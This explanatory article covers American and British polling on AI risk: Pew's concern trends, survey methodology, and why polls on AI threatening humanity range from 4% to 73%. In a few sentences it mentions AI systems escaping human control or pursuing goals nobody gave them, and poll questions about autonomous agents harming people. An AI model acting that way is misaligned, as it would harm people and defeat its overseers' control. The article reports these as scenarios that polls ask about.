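# How the Public Perceives AI Risk: High Stakes, Unease and Support for Regulation

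## What surveys of AI opinion measure

Public perception of AI risk is what people outside the field believe artificial intelligence could do to them and to society, and how they feel about it. The harms range from lost jobs and faked videos to AI systems that escape human control and cause human extinction. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, most of them from North America and Europe.

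Many people tell pollsters that AI may threaten humanity, but few name it when asked which issues matter most, and many describe what troubles them only in general words such as "scary". Someone who thought AI might end human life would presumably rank it above issues such as grocery prices. The mismatch probably arises partly because people mean something weaker than it sounds when they say AI may threaten humanity, and partly because the questions measure different things.

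The word "existential" is also ambiguous. In AI safety, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, and polls usually ask about it as a threat to human survival. People also call a question existential when it concerns the purpose of human life. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and that adults under 30 largely think it will make connection and creativity harder to come by. A person with those expectations could reasonably call AI existentially important without ever having thought about extinction. If a pollster then asks whether AI threatens "humanity", it is hard to know which meaning the person has in mind.

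Pollsters asked about AI only occasionally before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, and the number of surveys rose steadily over that period. Regular series were rare, though Germany had a monthly survey of a thousand people from 2020 to 2024, and a British government department asked about AI between 2019 and 2022. The review identified no long-running tracker in the United States as of January 2025, although Pew had by then asked Americans the same question four times. By autumn 2026, new polls on AI were appearing nearly every week. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from surveys in February and March 2026 and in June and July. Pew Research Center (2026) used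 a single June survey for both its figures on jobs and a separate report on chatbots and health.

### Feeling, likelihood, salience and policy preference

Polls on AI measure four things that readers often confuse. The first is feeling, or whether AI makes a person concerned, excited or both. The second is how likely the person thinks harm is, a prediction that need not come with any feeling. The third is salience, or how high AI ranks among the things the person cares about or votes on. The fourth is policy preference, or what the person wants a government or company to do.

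A 2024 Pew survey shows that support for regulating AI does not simply follow from unease about it. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* reports the results for 5,410 members of the public and 1,013 people who work on AI or study it. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited, 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, and 58% worried that the country would not go far enough in regulating it. Among the experts, only 15% felt more concerned than excited, and 56% expected a positive impact. Yet 56% of the experts also worried about too little regulation, almost the same share as the public.

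It also matters whether people expect AI to harm society or to harm them personally. In another Pew survey that the same article describes, 62% of adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers over 20 years, while 28% expected a major impact on themselves. (A major impact could also be a good one.) People who expect trouble mainly for others may have less reason to rank AI as their top issue, so this gap may be relevant to the puzzle about salience.

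Salience is the easiest of the four to misread, because a large share of worried people can be mistaken for a large amount of worry. Respondents who pick "more concerned than excited" report which feeling is stronger, but not how strong it is or how often it comes to mind, so someone faintly uneasy about chatbots counts the same as someone who lies awake over them.

Researchers have studied beliefs much more than feelings. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of questions in public opinion surveys concerned what people know or believe about AI, 7% concerned behaviour and 4% concerned emotional responses. The best-known American survey figure on AI is about feeling, the least studied of the three.

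### Pew's series on concern and excitement

That number comes from a question about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Respondents can choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew Research Center (2026) lists every reading since 2021, in percentages of US adults:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
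|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The December survey went out about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so the 14-point jump came in the first eight months that ordinary people could use such a system and read about it daily. The timing suggests a link to chatbots, though a single question cannot separate the effect of using them from the effect of news about them. A change of wording cannot explain the jump. Pew dropped an introduction that described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech, but it did so after the 2021 survey, before the jump.

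Between those two surveys, the "equally" group shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5. Most of the net shift toward concern therefore came from a group that had already reported some concern, which is a milder change than a swing from enthusiasm to alarm.

The overall "more concerned" share has stayed within two points since 2023, while AI systems have become much more capable. Opinion has shifted within age groups, however. Pew Research Center found that the "more concerned" share among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The rise among young adults has received most of the attention, but the fall in the older group is nearly as large, and it is harder to explain if everyone is supposed to grow more afraid as AI improves.

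### Who answers, and how precise the numbers are

Pew's 2026 figure comes from 3,488 people in a probability panel, a survey sample that the pollster recruits at random from the population. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew draws household addresses at random from a Postal Service file, writes to them, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. People cannot volunteer, as they do for an opt-in panel, where they sign up, often through online advertisements and usually for a small reward, and the pollster picks from those who have signed up.

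Most people invited at random to take a survey decline, so those who answer are not a random sample. Of the people who received Pew's recruitment survey, 12% responded. Of these, 74% agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026. That month's survey was answered by 86% of the active members in the sample, which makes the overall response rate about 3%. Pew then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party, religion and many other characteristics. The weighting works to the extent that people who join panels think like similar people who don't.

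Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind with 28 facts from government data and other reliable records. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the average error was 11.2 points in the opt-in samples and 3.6 in the probability panels, which is a reason for caution about any opt-in finding on what young people think of AI. All three probability panels also overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, because people who answer surveys are more likely to vote. Pew runs a probability panel and has an interest in the result. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue instead that the use of probability sampling no longer indicates whether a survey is accurate. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample.

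One problem with opt-in samples is that some people answer anything to collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% fell for at least one of four such traps. In the same sample, 7% said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions. Bogus answers on that scale can produce a small minority but not a majority, so if 8% of respondents in an opt-in poll report some startling belief about AI, few of them may actually hold it. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew, accepts in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that opt-in and probability-based polls may well agree on a broad question put to all adults.

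The margin of error covers only the error that comes from drawing a random sample. For a simple random sample it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at one half and n at 1,000, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, and 95 samples out of 100 would give a result within that distance of the true figure. The formula gives 1.7 points for Pew's 3,488 respondents, but Pew reports 1.8 because weighting reduces precision somewhat. The difference between two polls includes sampling error from both, so for two surveys this precise its margin is about 2.5 points. Pew's readings of 51%, 50% and 52% since 2024 are therefore no evidence of change in either direction.

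Subgroups have wider margins of error than the full sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, gives 6.9 points for a group of 200. It also says that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls, because nobody knows each person's chance of being in the sample. The plus-or-minus figure on such a poll comes from a statistical model and is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. None of these margins includes errors caused by badly worded questions.

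### How the question shapes the answer

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers about AI, which the firm transcribed and sorted. This method shows what comes to mind without prompting. But it favours people who talk easily, and someone has to decide whether to classify an answer like "it's just scary" as fear of job loss, fear of extinction or neither.

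A forced choice makes respondents pick between stated alternatives. The answers are easy to count, but they depend heavily on which alternatives are offered, and the impression they give depends on how the pollster reports them. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, 43% said that AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought it had more risks than benefits, and 14% thought the reverse. Someone who read only the last two figures would see two pessimists for every optimist and miss the largest group.

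Agree-or-disagree questions have a different fault, acquiescence bias, which is the tendency to agree with a statement because one is asked whether one agrees. YouGov measured it by giving random groups of Britons different versions of a question about Ukraine. When asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the government was not doing enough to help, 24% agreed. When the options were "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". Careless respondents make this bias worse. On one poor panel, better-educated people seemed the most likely to agree. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced this odd pattern to inattentive and fraudulent answers, and found that attention checks did not fully remove it. Pew's question on concern and excitement avoids the problem because it offers no statement to agree with and rotates the order of its first two options.

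Leading wording skewed answers more than the agree/disagree format did in YouGov's tests. Net support for Britain leaving the European Convention on Human Rights differed by 37 points between a statement that gave a reason for leaving and one that gave a reason for staying. YouGov describes the convention as a complicated topic on which the average respondent has no particularly strong opinion, a description that also fits AI policy fairly well.

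Results like these partly reflect non-attitudes, which are answers that people with no prior opinion make up on the spot. Pollsters can catch some of them by asking about things that don't exist. In 2022, the polling firm Ipsos found that 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about a politician it had invented. A "don't know" option catches more, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of AI survey questions included one. Pew's June 2026 survey shows what difference the option might make. When a question about jobs included "not sure", 14% chose it, while only 1% gave no answer to a question about concern and excitement that didn't include it. Some of the 37% who said they felt "equally concerned and excited" are surely torn between the two. Others may have no particular feeling about AI and have chosen the middle option, but the data don't show how many.

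### Who paid for the poll

Many AI polls come from organisations with a position on AI. In March 2026, two rival campaign groups each shared a poll of the same congressional primary in New York with the news site Transformer. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that Alex Bores led in the poll from the group that backs him and favours stronger AI safeguards, but not in the opposing group's poll.

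The sponsor's influence usually shows in the wording of the questions. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a survey by Blue Rose Research, whose report tested which messages about AI win votes for Democrats. One survey question asked respondents to choose between helping American workers, even at a cost to tech companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF is right that the question measures policy preference poorly, because a respondent who wants both, or neither, cannot say so.

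ITIF is a technology think tank with its own policy views, and another of its complaints is weaker. In the same survey, 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, while 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. ITIF treats the second result as the public's real view and the first as science fiction. But the two questions are about different things, and a person can consistently be hopeful about AI in general and expect harm from a superintelligent AI.

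A sponsor can also be open about its position and try to ask fairly, but small wording choices can still affect the answers. The Institute for Family Studies had campaigned against preemption, meaning federal law that would override the states' own AI laws, before it polled on AI policy. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the institute, states that history and the aim of wording every question neutrally. The institute's *Poll*, an earlier survey with YouGov, asked voters whether they supported Congress adding a preemption measure to "a military spending bill". The description was accurate, since the measure's backers hoped to put it there, but a voter could dislike adding AI law to a defence bill and have no view on preemption.

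## How many people think AI could threaten humanity

Between 4% and 73% of Americans see AI as a threat to humanity, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people how concerned they were about human survival. The lowest comes from the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), which asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Three other polls fall between them. YouGov (2025) conducted one for Yahoo. The London firm Public First conducted another for the news site Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents the third, a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

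| Poll | Date | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
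| Yahoo and YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether AI will someday destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Same adults | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
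| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Same adults | Single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |

Sampling error is only a few points in polls of this size, so it can't explain a spread of nearly 70 points. Some of the spread may be a real change in opinion since 2023, but most of it probably comes from differences between the questions.

### Why the figures differ

"Concerned" is the vaguest word in the table. Rethink Priorities noted its ambiguity in an early 2023 YouGov question about the possibility that AI might end the human race. People who say they are very concerned may mean that they think extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Almost anyone would find human extinction terrible, so a person can be very concerned about it and still think it unlikely.

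To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. In YouGov's poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

In the same YouGov poll, 44% said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, almost exactly the share who were concerned about it. If most people distinguished concern from probability, many more should have been concerned than thought extinction likely. Perhaps some respondents answered both questions based on their general feeling about AI. The distinction is sound, but it isn't clear how many people make it when answering a poll.

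Poll questions also differ in whether they concern what could happen or what is likely to happen. An AI system that "could potentially threaten" human survival may never do so, and humanity could survive if it did. Respondents could tell Quinnipiac they were concerned without expecting any harm, whereas the 27% in The Argument's poll said extinction was likely.

A claim that something "could" happen can be so weak that it is hard to deny. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, includes a question on whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and blackmailing users as examples. Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. A single case of blackmail would make "yes" the right answer, so we can learn almost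 nothing from the figure about how many people expect a catastrophe.

The Politico poll has a subtler version of the problem. It found that 17% of adults described the risk as "almost certain". Landymore (2026) takes this to mean they are almost certain AI could wipe everyone out (*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). But someone can be almost certain that AI could do this and still think it probably won't, so some of the 17% may have meant only that the danger is real.

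Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. If a question asks about "someday", someone who thinks in centuries may call many disasters likely. When Rethink Priorities asked the same people about two time frames, 9% considered extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The answer options were also the same, so the longer time frame is the obvious explanation for the difference.

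YouGov's question set no time limit and produced a figure of 44% that spring, twice the figure for 50 years. The lack of a time limit probably explains part of the gap, and the answer options another part. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which suits someone who sees a small but real chance. In YouGov's poll, the same person may have settled for "somewhat likely" and been counted in the 44%.

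The figure is even lower when people choose from a list of causes. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change came second, and AI also ranked behind asteroid impacts and pandemics. This question records only each person's top choice, so someone who thought nuclear war had a 20% chance of ending humanity and AI a 19% chance would count only toward nuclear war.

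Results for pandemics show how much the number of answers allowed matters. In the Rethink Priorities poll, where people could name one cause, 8% chose a pandemic. In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens select up to three, and 26% included a pandemic. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the polls, but the extra choices are a simpler explanation for the difference. AI's 4% in 2023 therefore shows that few people thought of AI first when they considered the end of the world, at least in the months after ChatGPT appeared. More than 4% may still have taken the danger seriously.

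Finally, the totals depend on which answers pollsters add together. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% combines the 17% who chose "almost certain", the 20% who chose "significant" and the 26% who chose "moderate". Counting only the stronger answers gives 38% and 37%, much closer to The Argument's 27%. A reasonable rough estimate for 2026 is that between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans see AI as a serious danger to humanity's survival. Many of the others are uneasy, but less strongly.

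The gap between Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27% is still hard to explain, since both polls asked about likelihood and were only about seven months apart. The Argument polled registered voters and Yahoo polled all adults, but that probably made little difference. In the Bullfinch Group survey, the two groups differed by three points on the question about dangerous uses. A real fall in worry is also unlikely, because Pew's measure of concern hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026.

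The difference in wording is a more likely explanation. "Destroy humanity" is less precise than "go extinct", and a respondent might take it to mean the collapse of society or the loss of what makes life human. Yahoo also asked respondents to rate how likely statements about AI's future were, a format that may produce something like acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Measuring how much each of these contributed would require testing both wordings on random halves of one sample.

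### One person's answers to every question

A hypothetical respondent, Ruth, has thought about AI and has settled views. She puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 1% within 10 years, 5% within 50 years and 10% ever. She thinks nuclear war is somewhat more likely to cause extinction. She is appalled by a 10% chance that everyone's descendants will never exist.

Someone who tells Quinnipiac they are very concerned about AI is counted in its 73%. If they also tell Politico's pollster that the risk is significant, because they would never board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, they are counted in its 63%. Two newspapers could fairly describe this person as alarmed about AI.

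Then The Argument asks her whether extinction from AI is likely, and she says no because she puts the chance at only ten per cent. She gives Yahoo the same answer about AI destroying humanity someday. In the Rethink Priorities survey she chooses "slightly likely" for the next 50 years, so she isn't counted in the 22%, and she names nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction. A reader who saw only these answers would think Ruth was calm about AI, even though her beliefs have stayed the same throughout.

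Many people may, like Ruth, be concerned about AI's threat to human survival without calling extinction likely. If the same people had answered both Quinnipiac's question and The Argument's, at least 46% of them (73 minus 27) would hold this view. The calculation is rough because the polls covered slightly different populations in different months, but it suggests that this view is common, and perhaps the most common.

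Unlike Ruth, few real respondents have separate probabilities in mind for 10 and 50 years. Her case shows only that the polls can disagree this much without anyone being confused or changing their mind.

### People who misuse AI, and AI that acts on its own

AI could threaten human survival if people used it to build a biological weapon, for example, or if AI systems pursued goals nobody gave them. AI safety researchers usually treat these as separate problems, because a perfectly obedient system would solve the second but could make the first worse. Survey respondents who worry about human survival may have either in mind.

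A Quinnipiac University poll asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans and 33% about AI agents, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. Most people chose humans even though the poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. This slightly overstates the result, because a forced choice measures how many people lean each way, not how strongly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Both findings can be true, because many of the 52% who fear other people more may also fear autonomous AI.

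"Harm to humanity" could also mean mass surveillance or large-scale fraud, not only extinction, so the 52% doesn't measure how many people think misuse will end the species. But the answers do suggest that many people don't think of AI risk as a machine acting against humans. People who have lived with cybercrime and nuclear weapons probably find it easier to imagine a bad person with a powerful tool.

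### CNN's poll and the "90%"

A CNN poll in September 2026 found higher percentages than any in the table, although the questions were not about extinction. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,206 adults online and by phone on 16 and 17 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Kim (2026) reports in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, for the South Korean news site iNews24, that 88% were concerned and 12% excited about the possibility that AI could one day surpass human intelligence. 82% were concerned that fast-moving AI could fundamentally change people's way of life.

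Some press reports misstated this finding. According to International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026), 90% of Americans are more fearful than excited about AI's rapid development. The correct figure is 75%, as reported in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) and *Опрос* (2026) from RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency. *Опрос* adds that 43% felt strongly fearful and concerned. "Nine in ten" is the rounded result for the question about AI surpassing human intelligence, where the exact figure was 88%. Kim's headline contains the same error, although the article's numbers are correct.

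The 88% figure is easy to over-interpret, even when it is reported correctly. In the same poll, 87% were more concerned than excited about the construction of data centres, though hardly anyone would argue that data centres are as dangerous as superhuman intelligence. Someone with only a mild dislike of either counts as concerned, so both figures are close to the maximum.

The lack of a middle option could help explain CNN's higher figure. The answers on human intelligence add up to 100%, as do those on data centres, so respondents evidently all took a side. Pew Research Center's question offers a middle option, which 37% chose in June. If Pew had made that group take a side, and just over six in ten had leaned toward concern, its 52% would have risen to CNN's 75%.

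CNN asked about AI's rapid growth and Pew asked about its use in daily life, so their similar figures aren't strictly comparable. KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reports another figure from September, when 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited. These polls could all reflect much the same public opinion.

News coverage made a similar change to the findings of Politico's poll. Respondents rated the size of a risk, but the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described these ratings as fear, and Landymore's used the word "terrified". International Business Times instead understated the results, writing that two-thirds of Americans rate AI's potential to destroy humanity as "moderate", when 26% chose that word and 37% chose something stronger.

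### Whether people hold these opinions at all

A more basic objection to all these figures is that most people may have hardly thought about extinction from AI before a pollster brings it up, so their answers may not reflect opinions they actually hold. Rethink Priorities raised this worry about its own survey. It described the topic as complicated and probably new to most respondents, and warned that such questions may collect "pseudo-opinions".

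Some of the polling fits the objection well. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. In the Yahoo poll two and a half years later, 61% called it very or somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). AI had become far more capable in the meantime, so any change in opinion should have been in the other direction. A simpler explanation is that many people will call either statement likely if asked about it.

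How a poll describes AI can also change the answers a great deal. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll that April, 48% did. Some of the difference comes from the answer options, since Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, and only 19% of its respondents chose the neutral option, against 46% of Monmouth's. But Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had also made people imagine something hostile. If so, many people's opinions about AI may not be firm.

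Answers to repeated poll questions about AI have barely changed. Concern about AI has been flat in Pew Research Center's surveys since 2023. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country in the spring of 2026 and 39% in the summer, a difference too small to count as a change. These totals are much steadier than Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, suggested when she said in a discussion of Jain's poll that public opinion on AI is still forming and that nothing about it is stable.

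However, stable totals are weaker evidence of real opinions than they seem, because random answers can also produce them. If nobody had an opinion about AI and human survival, and each person said "concerned" with a probability of 0.73, nearly every poll of 1,000 people would still report a figure within three points of 73%. If pollsters went back to the same people, about 61% (0.73² + 0.27²) would give the same answer both times by chance. To show that people hold real opinions, researchers would have to compare each person's two answers and find that clearly more than 61% of people gave the same one.

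Such comparisons are possible, because 1,241 of the 1,320 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey had also taken part in the spring. But the steady totals alone don't show how many of them gave the same answer both times. None of the repeated questions above is about human survival, either. The answers show that Americans' overall feeling about AI has stayed fairly constant, and a person can have that feeling without any view on extinction.

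The way the answers fit together is better evidence that people were not purely guessing. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more inclined to support a pause on some AI research, as were people who worried more. Random answers would not produce that pattern, but a general dislike of AI would if it led people to give the gloomier answer to each question. Daily worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to cause net harm than with expecting extinction, which offers some support for this explanation.

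Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their real views, perhaps for fear of seeming unhinged or naive, by asking respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Some people may have been reluctant to admit the belief, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were. The survey could not establish which explanation was right.

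Most people probably have a settled unease about AI, and many turn it into an estimate on the spot when a pollster asks how likely extinction is. The estimate then depends heavily on the wording of the question, which would explain why results are steady for general questions about AI but vary so much for questions about extinction.

People can hold a real opinion about AI risk even if they base it on what experts say, as most people do with asteroid impacts. In a Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. People who have never thought through how AI could cause extinction still have at least one reason to call the risk "moderate" if they have heard the people who build AI say that it could happen.

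## How people describe AI in their own words

A rating can show that someone is worried about AI, but not what worries them. To learn that, researchers have to let people answer in their own words. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) write in *From tools to thieves* that people often struggle to put into words how they perceive complex systems like AI, particularly when they have little experience with them. Common answers such as "scary" and "unsure" seem to support this.

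But people could find AI hard to describe for different reasons. They might have a definite worry and lack the words to express it. If so, we would expect them to leave questions blank or fall back on "scary" even when they have plenty of room to answer.

People who answer vaguely might instead know too little about AI to form a definite worry. If so, vague answers should come mainly from the people who know least, and become rarer as the public learns more.

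People might also give vague answers because they have mixed feelings about a future nobody can predict. They could list specific benefits and harms if asked, but would have trouble reaching an overall judgment, so "unsure" would be an honest summary. The same person can have all three difficulties, so the evidence can at best show which one accounts for most of the vagueness.

### One word for AI

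*Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a report from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), covers an online survey of 4,947 adults in July and August 2024. Respondents who had heard of AI typed the one word that best represented how they felt about it, and 3,225 gave a valid answer. The table shows the four most common words and "good", the only clearly positive word in the top twelve.

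| Word | Answers | Share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scary | 444 | 14% |
| Worried | 289 | 9% |
| Unsure | 159 | 5% |
| Concerned | 151 | 5% |
| Good | 116 | 4% |

"Scary" came first by a wide margin, and still 86% of people typed something else. The top four words together make up slightly less than a third of the answers. (Counting exact words may understate how common fear is, since "scary" and "frightening" count as different answers.)

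Only one person in twenty chose "unsure", the word that best fits the claim that people find AI hard to describe. However, someone who couldn't think of a word would probably have left the question blank. About 4,750 of the online respondents had heard of AI, so if all of them saw the question, roughly a third left it blank or typed something unusable. They may have struggled to find a word or been hurrying through a long survey.

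The wording of the question is a stronger reason not to treat "scary" as a sign of ignorance. The question asked for a feeling, and people who call AI scary may still understand it, just as a patient who is nervous about an operation may know exactly what the surgeon will do.

In the same survey, 71% said they could at least partially explain what AI is. The share who said they knew little or nothing about how data is used to train AI systems was also 71%. Both figures are self-ratings, and they are compatible because a person can know roughly what a chatbot does without knowing how a company makes one.

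The share who could explain AI had risen from 57% in the summer of 2022, and over the same two years the number of "scary" answers rose from 292 to 444. DSIT suggests that growing familiarity may not have made people more comfortable. Part of the increase in "scary" answers reflects a larger sample. The count rose by about half, but the share of all online respondents who gave that answer rose by about a third, from 6.8% to 9.0%. "Robot" fell from 228 answers to 103, perhaps because people now think of chatbots when they hear "AI".

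Among people aged 55 and over, the ten most common words all had negative connotations, while those aged 18 to 34 were more likely to type words such as "good" and "smart".

The one-word series appears to stop in 2024. DSIT (2026) has since published a much larger survey, conducted between November 2025 and March 2026, which asked 30,698 people to choose from a list of possible risks. Inaccurate information was chosen by 74%, privacy and security by 69%, and job losses by 63%. Only 3% had no concerns. People evidently recognize specific worries when they see them listed, but we can't tell from their choices whether they would have named the same worries unprompted.

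### Metaphors for how AI works

Cheng and colleagues tried to get around the supposed difficulty by asking for comparisons. They recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, surveying about 1,000 a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. After reading that some people use metaphors for abstract concepts, participants answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing the sentence "AI is like" in their own words. The researchers told them that they cared about how participants were thinking, not about accuracy. After screening, which included removing 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, 11,790 valid metaphors remained.

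To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to convert each one into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and used a program that looks for dense groups to sort about 80% of the metaphors into 50 clusters. They read the clusters and merged related ones through discussion until 20 groups remained. For example, they merged a cluster about a chef combining ingredients with another about stringing ideas together into a group called "synthesizer". Finally, they assigned a leftover metaphor to a group if its embedding was close enough to the group's average. About 90% of the metaphors ended up in one of the 20 groups.

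People most often compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared it to a thief.

The team also scored how human-like each metaphor made AI seem. They used a language model that estimates which word belongs in a gap, and compared the probability of a human pronoun with that of "it":

human-likeness = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

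To score "AI is a teacher", the model compares the probabilities of "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with that of "It is a teacher". Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "he" a probability of 0.5, "she" 0.2 and "it" 0.1. The combined probability of "he" and "she" is 7 times that of "it". The logarithm of this ratio is above zero, so the metaphor counts as human-like. "AI is a library" would presumably score below zero, because people seldom call a library "he" or "she". Each month's figure is the percentage of metaphors that score above zero.

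Warmth, meaning how friendly and caring AI sounds, needed a different method. The researchers took a tested list of words that people associate with warmth or coldness, averaged the embeddings of the warm words, and subtracted the average of the cold ones. The result is a direction in the space of meanings that runs from cold to warm:

warmth = cos( embedding of the metaphor, average of warm words − average of cold words )

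The cosine is 1 if the metaphor points exactly toward warmth, 0 if it is unrelated to warmth, and −1 if it points exactly toward coldness. Competence scores work the same way, using words for ability and inability.

In people's descriptions of AI, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41% over the period, while competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The rise in warmth may be small in absolute terms, because the 41% is relative to the starting level on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, a move from 0.10 to 0.14 would be a rise of 40%.

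The scores for single answers also look unreliable. The metaphors scored as having positive warmth include "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief", neither of which is friendly. Errors like these may mostly cancel out in an average of a thousand answers, so the monthly trend is probably more reliable than any one score. The safest conclusion is probably that people increasingly described AI with words used for helpful people, which leaves open how fond of AI they were.

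### Why the metaphors got warmer while people stayed concerned

Concern in Pew's yearly polls stayed flat while the metaphors were getting warmer, so the two trends need not contradict each other.

More importantly, people answering the metaphor prompt were asked how AI works, while Pew asked people how it makes them feel. A chatbot answers questions politely and drafts letters on request, so people who like AI and people who fear it can both accurately call it an "assistant." The description can even be a reason for the fear, because an assistant that is always available and costs very little is a threat to anyone who assists people for a living.

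The samples differ as well. Cheng and colleagues matched theirs to the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but people who do paid tasks online may use chatbots more than other people do.

The metaphors people use for AI are somewhat related to how much they trust it. A statistical model using only demographics, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to about 15%, and adding the metaphors' human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. People whose metaphors suggested more warmth and competence tended to trust AI more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

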